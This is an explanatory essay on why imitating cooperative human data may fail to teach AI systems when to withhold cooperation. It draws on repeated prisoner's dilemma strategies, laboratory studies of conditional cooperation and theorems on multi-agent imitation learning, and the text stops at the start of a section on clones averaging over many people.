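# Why imitating cooperative human data may fail to teach AI systems when to withhold cooperation

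## Conditional cooperation and learning by imitation

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who exploit it. Most people cooperate in roughly this way. An AI system that learns by imitating polite, cooperative human text may learn to cooperate without learning when to stop, since such text may contain few situations in which anyone needed to stop. This would make the system easy to exploit.

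### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means taking the action that benefits both sides, at some personal sacrifice or risk, while defecting means gaining by making the other player worse off. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but two players who both defect earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3.

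In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to what happened before, so a player who defects in one round may do worse in later ones. When the game is played only once, a player's choice cannot affect how the partner behaves later.

A strategy is a rule for choosing moves. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every round after that. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). Generous tit-for-tat works like tit-for-tat but answers a fixed fraction of defections with cooperation, which keeps a single mistake from setting off a long exchange of retaliation.

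All six strategies are memory-one, meaning they choose the next move using only the outcome of the last round. Five probabilities fully describe any such strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. In the table, the first letter of an outcome is the player's own move and the second is the partner's, so CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected. The last two columns give what a partner earns over ten rounds.

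| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Partner who always defects earns | Partner who always cooperates earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
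| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one time in three) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 26 on average | 30 |

Over ten rounds, a constant defector earns 5 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, for a total of 50. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates earns 30 against either. Always cooperating therefore earns 20 points less than always defecting when the other player is an unconditional cooperator, and 16 points more when the other player is tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also earns more than the unconditional cooperator against a constant defector, with 9 points rather than 0.

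A conditional strategy does not always make cooperation the better choice for its partner. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, for a total of 30, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat makes cooperation the better choice only if it forgives fewer than four in nine defections. The reciprocity gap, a rough measure of how conditional a player is, is the chance that the player cooperates after its partner cooperated minus the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. The gap is 1 for tit-for-tat, two thirds for the generous version in the table, and 0 for both always cooperate and always defect.

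In the ten-round example, a partner who knows which round is the last can gain by cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth. This earns 32 against tit-for-tat, which has no round left in which to retaliate. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 94 people played hundreds of ten-round games. Most players defected earlier and earlier as they gained experience, but a significant minority kept cooperating conditionally.

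### What a learning partner makes of a pure cooperator

The table shows what a partner could gain by exploiting an unconditional cooperator. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested whether a partner that learns from experience would discover this, using a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. The players were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Networks rewarded only for their own points learned to take every coin, while networks rewarded for the sum of both players' points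 learned to take only their own colour.

The researchers built a reciprocating player from these two behaviours. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running estimate of how much the partner has gained by not cooperating. When the total passes a threshold, it behaves selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. In matches between finished players, a selfish partner earned 109 points on average against the pure cooperator, while a cooperative partner earned 68. Against the reciprocating player, the selfish partner earned 32 and the cooperative one 65. As in the ten-round example, selfishness earned more against the pure cooperator, and cooperation earned more against the reciprocating player.

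Next they fixed one player as a "teacher" and trained a new, purely selfish learner against it. Learners with a purely cooperative teacher learned to exploit it. Learners with a selfish teacher also learned to grab coins, but more slowly, because a fully trained selfish player reaches the coins first. Learners with the reciprocating teacher learned to cooperate, and both players scored more than two selfish players do.

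No agent in this experiment learned by imitation, so the experiment cannot show that imitation loses the conditions on cooperation, but it does bear on what happens if imitation does lose them. An unconditional cooperator can turn a partner that merely pursues its own reward into an exploiter, so exploitation can also come from partners that did not start with bad intentions. The evidence is from one small game. The researchers could not repeat the retraining in a modified version of the video game Pong because they found the learning algorithm too unstable.

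The reciprocating teacher was also built deliberately. In a separate experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich had selfish agents learn memory-one strategies by playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, and every game started as if both players had just cooperated. Robust cooperation emerged only when the payoffs made cooperating the better move in every round, and a game with those payoffs is no longer a dilemma.

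Withholding cooperation also requires noticing that the other side has defected, which is harder outside a two-move game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built a player for a fishing game in which neither side can see what the other catches across the lake. The player tracks only its own total reward, cooperating while that total stays above a threshold and acting selfishly otherwise. The researchers computed the threshold from simulated games with cooperative and with selfish partners. A partner who has cheated can speed up the return to cooperation by handing over extra reward. But the player can detect defection too late. In a version of Pong where defection caused rare but heavy losses, selfish partners could exploit it in short games before those losses showed up.

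### How people cooperate in the laboratory

If people cooperated unconditionally, an imitator would have no conditions to miss. The classic evidence that most people do not comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), which reports an experiment with 44 Zurich students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A contributed token was therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. This setup, known as a public goods game, is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more choices.

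The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined that member's actual contribution, with real money at stake. They played only once, so no one had a reputation to protect.

Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen students, or about 30%, gave nothing whatever the others did. Six (14%) gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token, which was the closest anyone in the sample came to unconditional cooperation.

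Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found conditional cooperation to be the most common pattern. Free riding, which means giving nothing regardless of what others give, was frequent, and unconditional cooperation above a minimal level was very rare. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, cite that review's average share of conditional cooperators as 61.7%, with individual studies ranging from 40.7% to 77.6%. In their own experiment the share was 45% in pairs and 48% in groups of four and of eight, so the behaviour does not depend on being in a large group.

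Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, had 232 people play an online prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. They asked everyone how they would respond to each opening move. Of these people, 57.8% would cooperate only if the first player did, 33.6% would always defect, 4.7% would always cooperate, and 3.9% would do the opposite of whatever the first player did. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, another prisoner's dilemma experiment, even the more altruistic participants rarely cooperated while expecting their partner to defect. Such choices made up only 2.8% of their one-shot decisions and stayed below 6% in repeated play.

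It is unclear how much of this behaviour is reciprocity. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) notes in its review of earlier experiments that people also contribute when their "partners" are machines that pick amounts at random. A wish to repay kindness does not explain that. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that confused players may pass for conditional cooperators in the public goods game. When their participants played both games, only 13.8% counted as free riders in the public goods game, while 33.6% always defected in the simpler one. Motives matter less for an imitator, which copies behaviour, but the doubt is still a reason to prefer the lower estimates of how many people cooperate conditionally.

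The label "conditional cooperator" is also broad. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* reports a questionnaire that 265 people in Hungary completed without payment. By the 2001 definition, 80.4% were conditional cooperators, but only 42.6% matched the others' contributions exactly. A person's type can also change over time. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) classed 67% of their participants as conditional cooperators at the outset and 21.6% as unconditional defectors. Only 26% of participants kept the same strategy over the ten rounds that followed, and the general drift was towards less cooperation.

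### How human data enter a language model

Language models take in human behaviour in stages, and only some of these are imitation.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. It receives a very large body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). The resulting model, called a base model, imitates everyone who wrote the text, including swindlers, hard bargainers and people who have run out of patience. It may continue an angry letter as readily as a thank-you note, depending on how the text begins.

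Assistant training turns the base model into a helpful assistant. It commonly begins with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a request and a good reply. People write many of these, and other AI models write some. The model is still trained by prediction, but it now learns to predict the demonstrator's reply to each request. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, which means learning to imitate by predicting the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The worry about cooperative data applies most directly at this stage because developers pick demonstrations for being helpful and courteous. The demonstrations may therefore favour cooperation over quarrels, although the base model's training data contained both.

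Training on ratings works differently. The model writes its own replies, and raters, human or automated, judge which of two is better. In the usual version, a second model learns to predict those judgements and turns them into a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well, typically with a penalty for straying far from the model that the demonstrations produced:

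maximise: expected score − β × (distance from the earlier model)

β sets the weight of the penalty. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, can replace the raters.

This last stage differs from imitation because nobody shows the model the right reply, and the model can arrive at behaviour that no demonstrator displayed. Imitation still influences the result somewhat, because the model starts from what it learned by copying and the penalty keeps it close to that starting point. But ratings could teach a model to withhold cooperation, provided that the rated conversations include a partner who takes advantage and that the raters prefer the reply that stops going along. Raters cannot express that preference when they compare two courteous answers to a courteous request.

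## Why a record of mutual cooperation does not show when to stop

The argument that imitation can lose the conditions on cooperation rests on three premises:

1. Conditional and unconditional cooperators behave identically while the partner cooperates. They differ only in what they do after the partner defects.
2. Polite, cooperative demonstrations contain few situations that follow a defection, or none.
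3. Imitation training corrects a learner only in the situations that the demonstrations contain.

The training therefore leaves open what the learner will do when a partner defects. Concluding that the learner will keep cooperating requires assuming that it behaves in unfamiliar situations as it did in familiar ones.

Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the weaker claim about AI agents in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). Baker argues against simply training agents to always cooperate with people, because these agents will also meet uncooperative humans and machines. If agents see only cooperation in training, "any defection will be out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data, and developers will probably have no guarantees about what the agents do. Baker was writing about agents trained together by reinforcement learning,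 but the argument also applies to imitation because it depends only on what the training contains. The paper also considers training on human data from many kinds of social dilemma, which would include the situations that purely cooperative data lack. Baker expects this to work in the short term, though perhaps only up to a limit.

### Why a longer record does not help

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner updates its beliefs. The learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each strategy before seeing any evidence. It then multiplies each prior by the probability that the strategy would have produced the record:

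P(strategy | record) ∝ P(strategy) × P(record | strategy)

Suppose the learner watches a player for n rounds in which both sides always cooperate. A player using always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger cooperates in the first round and continues as long as both sides have cooperated so far, so each strategy gives this record a probability of 1. The learner therefore multiplies all three priors by the same number, and their relative sizes don't change.

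For example, a learner might start with 50% on always cooperate, 30% on tit-for-tat, 10% on grim trigger and 10% on always defect. The first cooperative move rules out always defect, and the other three rise to 56%, 33% and 11%. They stay there however long the record of mutual cooperation runs. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help the learner tell these three apart if the record contains none. If players make the opposite of their intended move 1% of the time, all three strategies give the player's n cooperative moves a probability of 0.99ⁿ.

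Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how many observations a learner needs when players make mistakes with a small probability ε. Their observer watches M pairs of players who all follow the same memory-one rule, and sees each pair's last outcome and next moves. If M is much larger than 1/ε, the observer sees enough mistakes to work out how best to respond to the population. If M is much smaller, the observer's beliefs stay at the prior. They illustrated this with a population that almost always defects, setting M to about 1/√ε. With one mistake in 10,000 moves, the observer had 100 observations, too few to change its beliefs.

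Their model also limits the argument, because when mistakes keep occurring, an observer who sees the whole history can distinguish both tit-for-tat and grim trigger from always cooperate. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players start taking turns retaliating, and over the long run they spend only a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation. Two grim trigger players end up defecting almost all the time. The three strategies are indistinguishable only in records where nobody defects. Such records can arise when interactions are short or when developers discard the conversations that went badly.

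### Punishments that nobody carries out

Cooperation can depend on the threat of a punishment that never happens. Two grim trigger players may cooperate because each expects a defection to end the cooperation for good. As long as both expect this, neither defects, so even a complete record of their relationship contains no punishment.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this kind of situation in general terms. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to what it believes the others will do, and those beliefs are correct along the equilibrium path, which is the course that play actually takes. Beliefs about what would happen off the path can be false. Since the players never leave the path, they never observe anything that contradicts those beliefs.

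A player might cooperate for fear of retaliation from a partner who would never retaliate, and by cooperating, never learn that the fear is mistaken. Similarly, an AI system that cooperates unconditionally could do well for a long time, as long as its partners assume that it would respond to exploitation. A partner who tested that assumption would find that the system keeps cooperating even when exploited.

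Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* why such mistakes can last. If someone tries a bad policy because of a false belief, the policy's failure is evidence against the belief. But no such evidence appears when a false belief keeps someone from trying a good policy, so only enough experimentation can correct the mistake.

In their example, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. When one country occasionally refuses, the investor moves everything to the other. The agency's economists therefore estimate that a country gains nothing by refusing and 3.3 on average by granting a monopoly. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest, and each country would gain 4. The agency's data include refusals by one country but none by both at once, which would have exposed the economists' mistake.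 A learner's data could likewise include some defections but not the kind it needs.

### What a few defections would add

Suppose the record does contain a defection, and players still make the opposite of their intended move 1% of the time. After a partner defects, a tit-for-tat player defects with probability 0.99 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.01, so a recorded retaliation is 99 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate. An ideal learner therefore needs very few examples to tell the two strategies apart. Even if it began with only a 0.1% belief in tit-for-tat, and the rest on always cooperate, its belief in tit-for-tat would rise to 9% after one retaliation, 91% after two and 99.9% after three.

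But people are less predictable than tit-for-tat. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them in versions where a computer reversed some moves at random. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, participants in these noisy games still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without noise. Suppose a patient reciprocator cooperates 70% of the time after a first defection. An unconditional cooperator who cooperates 99% of the time is then only about 1.4 times as likely to give a cooperative reply. Players using the most common cooperative strategies in the noisy games waited for two or three defections before punishing. In a record that contains only isolated defections, they look the same as unconditional cooperators.

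A few clear retaliations may be enough for an ideal learner, but a neural network learns by reducing its average prediction loss. Each recorded action adds −ln p to the total, in units called nats. Suppose the demonstrators play tit-for-tat with 1% mistakes, while the model has learned to always cooperate with 1% mistakes. Their predictions differ only in rounds that follow a partner's defection. In those rounds the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the move that the demonstrators nearly always make, so its expected loss is:

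−0.99 ln 0.01 − 0.01 ln 0.99 ≈ 4.56 nats

A model that had learned tit-for-tat would have an expected loss of 0.056 nats in the same rounds, about 4.50 nats lower. If only 1 round in 10,000 follows a defection, the error adds 4.50 / 10,000, or 0.00045 nats, to the average loss, an increase of less than 1%. Estimating the rate of mistakes at 1.33% instead of 1% in every round would raise the average loss by about as much. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn the right response to defection, and a developer who watched only the average loss would hardly notice whether the model had learned it.

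The result depends heavily on how rare rounds following a defection are. With a 1% mistake rate and no filtering, they would make up at least 1 round in 100, and the same error would add 0.045 nats, raising the average loss by about 80%. The rate could fall to 1 in 10,000 if someone removed around 99% of these rounds from the data.

Weak training pressure can still be enough to teach a model how to respond to defection. Even at the lower rate, a million rounds would contain about 100 responses to defection, and the model would incur a large loss on each one it got wrong. A flexible model trained for long enough would probably learn the pattern. The risk that it won't is greater if training stops early or if the model fails to recognise that these rounds call for a different response.

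### Learning to forgive takes longer records

Examples of retaliation show a learner that cooperation is conditional, but not when to resume it. The table gives each strategy's chance of cooperating in the next round, assuming a 1% error rate.

| What happened in the last round | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
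| Both defected | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are equally likely to retaliate, so a retaliation does not favour either. They differ only when the partner makes amends by cooperating while the player is still punishing. A return to cooperation by the player then favours tit-for-tat by 99 to 1. But many quarrels may end before anyone makes amends. If only one in ten of the rounds that follow a defection led to such an attempt, getting forgiveness wrong would add 0.000045 nats to the average loss in the example above.

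Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, tested whether people can infer strategies from records of play. They showed 46 people ten-round histories and asked them to draw the rule that had most likely produced one player's moves. In one history, the partner defected from the fifth round to the end, and the player defected from the sixth. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both fit this history. Eighteen people drew grim trigger and twelve drew tit-for-tat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

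In two other histories the partner resumed cooperating after defecting, so the two strategies produced different moves. For the history that fitted grim trigger, 23 people drew grim trigger and one drew tit-for-tat, and for the history that fitted tit-for-tat, 23 drew tit-for-tat and nobody drew grim trigger. Many other participants drew different rules, but hardly anyone confused these two strategies once the record showed a partner returning to cooperation.

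*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), also by Fudenberg and Levine, studies learners who can experiment and finds that their false beliefs last longer when they concern events two or more steps away from normal play. Its example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house, and if the accused survived, the accuser died. Potential criminals could learn from experience whether crime led to punishment. But people could test whether the river really punished false accusers only after a crime, and crimes were rare, so even patient, rational accusers would have had little reason to experiment. Forgiveness is similarly a second step, because someone must first defect and provoke retaliation. The formal result covers games in which each player moves at most once, so it applies to repeated cooperation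 only by analogy.

### How the learner's prior fills the gap

When the data fit several strategies, the learner's choice depends on its prior. Cusson and Engle-Warnick's participants had strong priors. One history fitted grim trigger, tit-for-tat and a rule that cooperates four times and then defects whatever the partner does. Of the 46 participants, 21 drew grim trigger, 11 tit-for-tat and only one the counting rule. Most of them apparently assumed that the player had stopped cooperating because of something the partner did. Participants earned a bonus for drawing the same rule as someone else, so their answers may partly reflect what they thought others would find obvious. None of the histories showed uninterrupted mutual cooperation, so the experiment cannot show what people would infer from that.

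Knowing what players want can also help. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about one another's payoffs to form beliefs about untested situations. In the monopoly example, an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could have worked out that the investor would stay even if both countries refused.

A learner that knows how people usually behave might reach the right conclusion from a purely cooperative record. In Eichenseer and Moser's experiment, conditional cooperators outnumbered unconditional ones by about twelve to one. After seeing someone cooperate with a cooperator, a learner with that ratio as its prior would assign a probability of about 92% to the person being a conditional cooperator. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) found a similar pattern in repeated games. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's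 Dilemma*, they asked people directly for their strategies, and the majority chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

A learner that prefers simple rules would favor "always cooperate" over "cooperate unless the partner has defected". If it starts out 90% confident in "always cooperate" and 10% confident in tit-for-tat, it will still be 90% confident in "always cooperate" after any amount of mutual cooperation.

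A self-interested learner might even conclude that it should defect. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the observer chooses the strategy it expects to earn the most against the rules that could explain what it saw. When nearly everyone cooperates, three rules fit: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after both players have defected. If the observer considers these equally likely, it plays win-stay lose-shift as long as a cooperator gives up less than two ninths of what the partner gains. If a cooperator gives up more than that, the observer adopts a rule that cooperates only after mutual defection. An imitator copies behaviour and does not calculate the most profitable response, so it need not adopt that rule, but the example shows that unconditional cooperation is only one possible outcome.

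The closest thing a neural network has to a prior is the way its design and earlier training shape its behaviour in situations the demonstrations do not cover. For an assistant, that includes whatever the base model learned from text about quarrels, swindles and reconciliations. A model trained on purely cooperative demonstrations could therefore still retaliate and forgive as people do, but it could also keep cooperating with someone who exploits it, or stop cooperating and never resume. The demonstrations alone do not determine which it will do.

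## What behavioural cloning guarantees when partners can change their behaviour

Behavioural cloning penalises a learner's errors only in the recorded situations, but a low error there still limits how much reward the learner can lose over a whole game. Suppose a game lasts H rounds, and let ε be the average difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's action probabilities in the situations that the demonstrator met. The learner departs from the demonstrator about εH times per game. After each departure, it may face an unfamiliar situation and do badly for the rest of the game. The total loss is therefore at most on the order of εH × H, or εH². With an error of 1 in 10,000 and a game of 100 rounds, this limit is about one round's worth of reward.

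The guarantee assumes that partners keep behaving as they did in the recorded data. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when they change their behaviour.

### The value gap and the regret gap

The learner is a mediator, such as a routing app that suggests a route to each driver. It learns from an expert's recommendations, perhaps those of an earlier version of the app, and has no information about what each driver wants. Drivers see only their own recommendations and are free to ignore them. A deviation φ is a rule that maps the situation and a driver's recommendation to the action the driver actually takes.

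Write J_i(σ) for the total reward that driver i expects when everyone obeys mediator σ, and J_i(σ, φ) for what driver i expects when driver i deviates and everyone else obeys. Tang and colleagues compare two measures of how well the learner has copied the expert:

value gap = max over i of [J_i(expert) − J_i(learner)]

regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = regret(learner) − regret(expert)

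The value gap is the most any driver loses from the change of mediator if everyone obeys. Regret is the most any driver could gain by disobeying. If a mediator has zero regret, no driver has a reason to disobey, and game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium.

With a single agent, the two gaps are equal. Regret is then the best achievable reward minus the actual reward, and the best achievable reward is the same under either mediator, so it cancels. With several agents it no longer cancels, because a deviator's earnings depend on what the mediator tells the others to do afterwards. A short piece of algebra shows where the difference lies:

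J_i(learner, φ) − J_i(learner) =
[J_i(learner, φ) − J_i(expert, φ)] + [J_i(expert, φ) − J_i(expert)] + [J_i(expert) − J_i(learner)]

The last bracket is the ordinary loss from imperfect copying, which cloning keeps small. The middle bracket is what the deviator would gain under the expert, which the learner cannot change. The first bracket is how much higher the deviator's reward from deviating is under the learner than under the expert. Cloning does not control this difference, because the deviation can lead to situations that the expert never met.

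### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues proved that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when the learner copies the expert's recorded behaviour exactly. In their example, two players receive the same rewards and choose among three actions, a1, a2 and a3.

- **s0** is the start. Expert and learner both recommend a1 to each player, and if both obey, the game moves to s2.
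- **s2, s4, s6 and so on** form the lower path. It pays nothing, whatever the players do.
- **s1** is where the game goes if player 1 switches to a2 at the start. Here the expert recommends a3 to both players, but the learner recommends a1 to both.
- **s3, s5, s7 and so on** form the upper path, which pays 1 point per round. The players get there from s1 if player 1 plays a2 while player 2 plays a1.

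As long as both players obey, the game follows the lower path under either mediator, so even an infinitely long record of play never includes s1. Now suppose player 1 plays a2 in both s0 and s1. The expert tells player 2 to play a3 in s1, so the players miss the upper path and player 1 gains nothing. Under the learner, player 2 plays a1 in s1, and the players collect a point in each of the remaining H − 2 rounds. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is H − 2. In a game of 100 rounds, the regret gap is 98 points and the value gap is 0.

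Nobody is exploited in this game, since the deviation benefits both players. The learner could also guess the right recommendation for s1, but the theorem rules out any guarantee that it will.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, imitating cooperative data can leave a player open to exploitation. The expert recommends tit-for-tat to both players, so the record contains only mutual cooperation. The learner recommends cooperation in every situation. Its recommendations match the expert's in every recorded round, and if both players follow either set of recommendations, they earn 30 each.

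A player who always defects earns 50 under the learner and 14 under the expert. The decomposition becomes:

50 − 30 = (50 − 14) + (14 − 30) + (30 − 30)

20 = 36 − 16 + 0

The copying error is zero, and this deviation would have lost 16 points against the expert. The whole gain comes from the first bracket, which measures the missing retaliation. The best deviation against the expert is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2 points. The regret gap is therefore 20 − 2 = 18 points. Over n rounds it is 2n − 2, or 198 points for 100 rounds.

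### Why the guarantee depends on coverage

Behavioural cloning regains some guarantee if the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Tang and colleagues call the record β-covered if every situation makes up at least a share β of it. They also assume that one wrong step loses at most u points if the expert plays the rest of the game. Under these assumptions, a clone's regret gap is at most on the order of εuH / β.

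The division by β is needed because ε is an average. If a situation makes up a share β of the record, a learner's error there can be as high as ε / β without its average error exceeding ε. A partner who deviates can make a rare situation common. In the previous section's example, 1 round in 10,000 followed a defection. A clone that gives the wrong response in all of those rounds and no others has an average error of about 1 in 10,000. But against a partner who always defects, it is wrong in every round after the first.

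The researchers also constructed a game in which the regret gap does grow this fast, so a better proof could not remove the 1/β. This factor can be very large when the right response depends on the whole history. Ten rounds of a two-move game can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, so at least one history must make up less than a millionth of the record. Letting the learner practise in the environment does not help by itself. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the learner to pursue it, has the same dependence on 1/β.

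Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid it. One of them, MALICE, keeps the original record but changes how much each situation counts. For every possible deviation, it weights each situation by how often it would arise under that deviation, divided by how often it appears in the record. A situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded rounds but nearly all rounds against a defector would count almost 10,000 times as much. The learner then trains on the deviation with the largest reweighted error. MALICE still needs some coverage, because it can't reweight a situation that never appears in the record.

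BLADES does not need coverage, but it needs an expert who can answer questions. It runs the current learner against every possible deviation, asks the expert what to recommend in the situations that arise, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Both algorithms reduce the bound on the regret gap to the order of εuH. They are idealised, since the number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of situations, and the paper leaves practical versions to future work. For an AI assistant, a rough counterpart of BLADES would be to have the people who write demonstrations interact with a partner who exploits them, and record how they respond.

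These worst-case theorems show that games exist in which a good clone is easy to exploit, but not how common such games are. A language model in a negotiation also differs from the clones in the theorems, because it is one of the parties rather than a mediator directing all of them, and because it has usually learned from a great deal of other text before it sees any demonstrations. The theorems therefore do not predict how often language models fail in this way, but they do show that low error on cooperative demonstrations does not guarantee that a model will withstand exploitation.

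### Later results on learning equilibria from demonstrations

Requiring the expert to visit every situation is stricter than necessary. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the record only needs to cover the situations that a partner would bring about when responding as profitably as possible to the clone. The paper also proves that without this coverage, no method working from a fixed record can be sure of success, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the situation. In the paper's simulations, cloning failed completely when this coverage was missing, while an algorithm that could query the expert succeeded. When coverage was good, cloning sometimes needed less data than that algorithm.

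A few months later, in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), Freihaut, Viano and colleagues found that covering the sensible deviations is not enough. In their three-situation example, player 2 chooses at the start between a safe situation worth nothing to either side and a contest that favours player 1 when both play well. Entering the contest against the expert would be a mistake, so player 2 never does it and the record contains no contests. The clone of player 1 therefore has no examples of how to play one, and player 2 can exploit the clone by entering the contest.

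The same could happen with human demonstrators. Few partners would try to exploit people known to defend themselves well, so the people best able to teach a learner how to respond to exploitation may leave the fewest examples of it. Freihaut and colleagues also proved that no method that works from a fixed record can improve on the rate at which cloning needs more data as the permitted error shrinks. The weakness lies mainly in the record, so fitting the same record better would not remove it.

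Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) proved in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a low cloning error does keep the clone close to an equilibrium when the demonstrated strategy is best for each player whatever the others do. This exception does not cover conditional cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat does well against another tit-for-tat player, but always defecting earns more against an unconditional cooperator.

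Generalisation is a more promising way around the impossibility proofs. The proofs assume that the learner has no information about situations missing from its data, but a neural network may generalise from similar situations it has seen. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that cloning can produce an unexploitable strategy from data that doesn't cover every situation, if the learner represents situations in a way that captures the relevant similarities between them. They tested three representations in a two-player race on a three-by-three grid. With two of them, the clone fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. With the third, which used features from a neural network, the clone became unexploitable as the amount of data grew.

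Neural networks did not solve the problem in their other games. In noughts and crosses, a neural clone of a perfect player remained exploitable. In Connect Four, where the first player can force a win, the researchers cloned a perfect first player and matched it against opponents of varying strength. The clone won none of its games against an opponent trained to beat it, and only 54% against the weakest opponent, a solver with a lot of random noise in its play. A learner that had collected expert advice in a wider range of positions won 21% and 97% against the same two opponents. The weak opponents were not designed to exploit the clone, but their mistakes may have been enough to take it into positions that rarely occur in a perfect player's games.

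Exploitability is also hard to detect from recorded data. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed dataset may reveal only a small part of how a game works, so it is generally infeasible even to verify that a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) reports that in games with very large populations, an agent may earn high rewards while remaining far from equilibrium. Its upper bound on how far a clone can be from equilibrium grows exponentially with the length of the game, which is a weak guarantee but not evidence that clones actually do that badly. To find out how a clone responds to exploitation, a developer has to test it with partners that try to exploit it.

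### When a clone averages over many people

So far, the record has come from one expert with one strategy, but human data come from many people who follow different rules. This creates a problem even when the record contains many defections.

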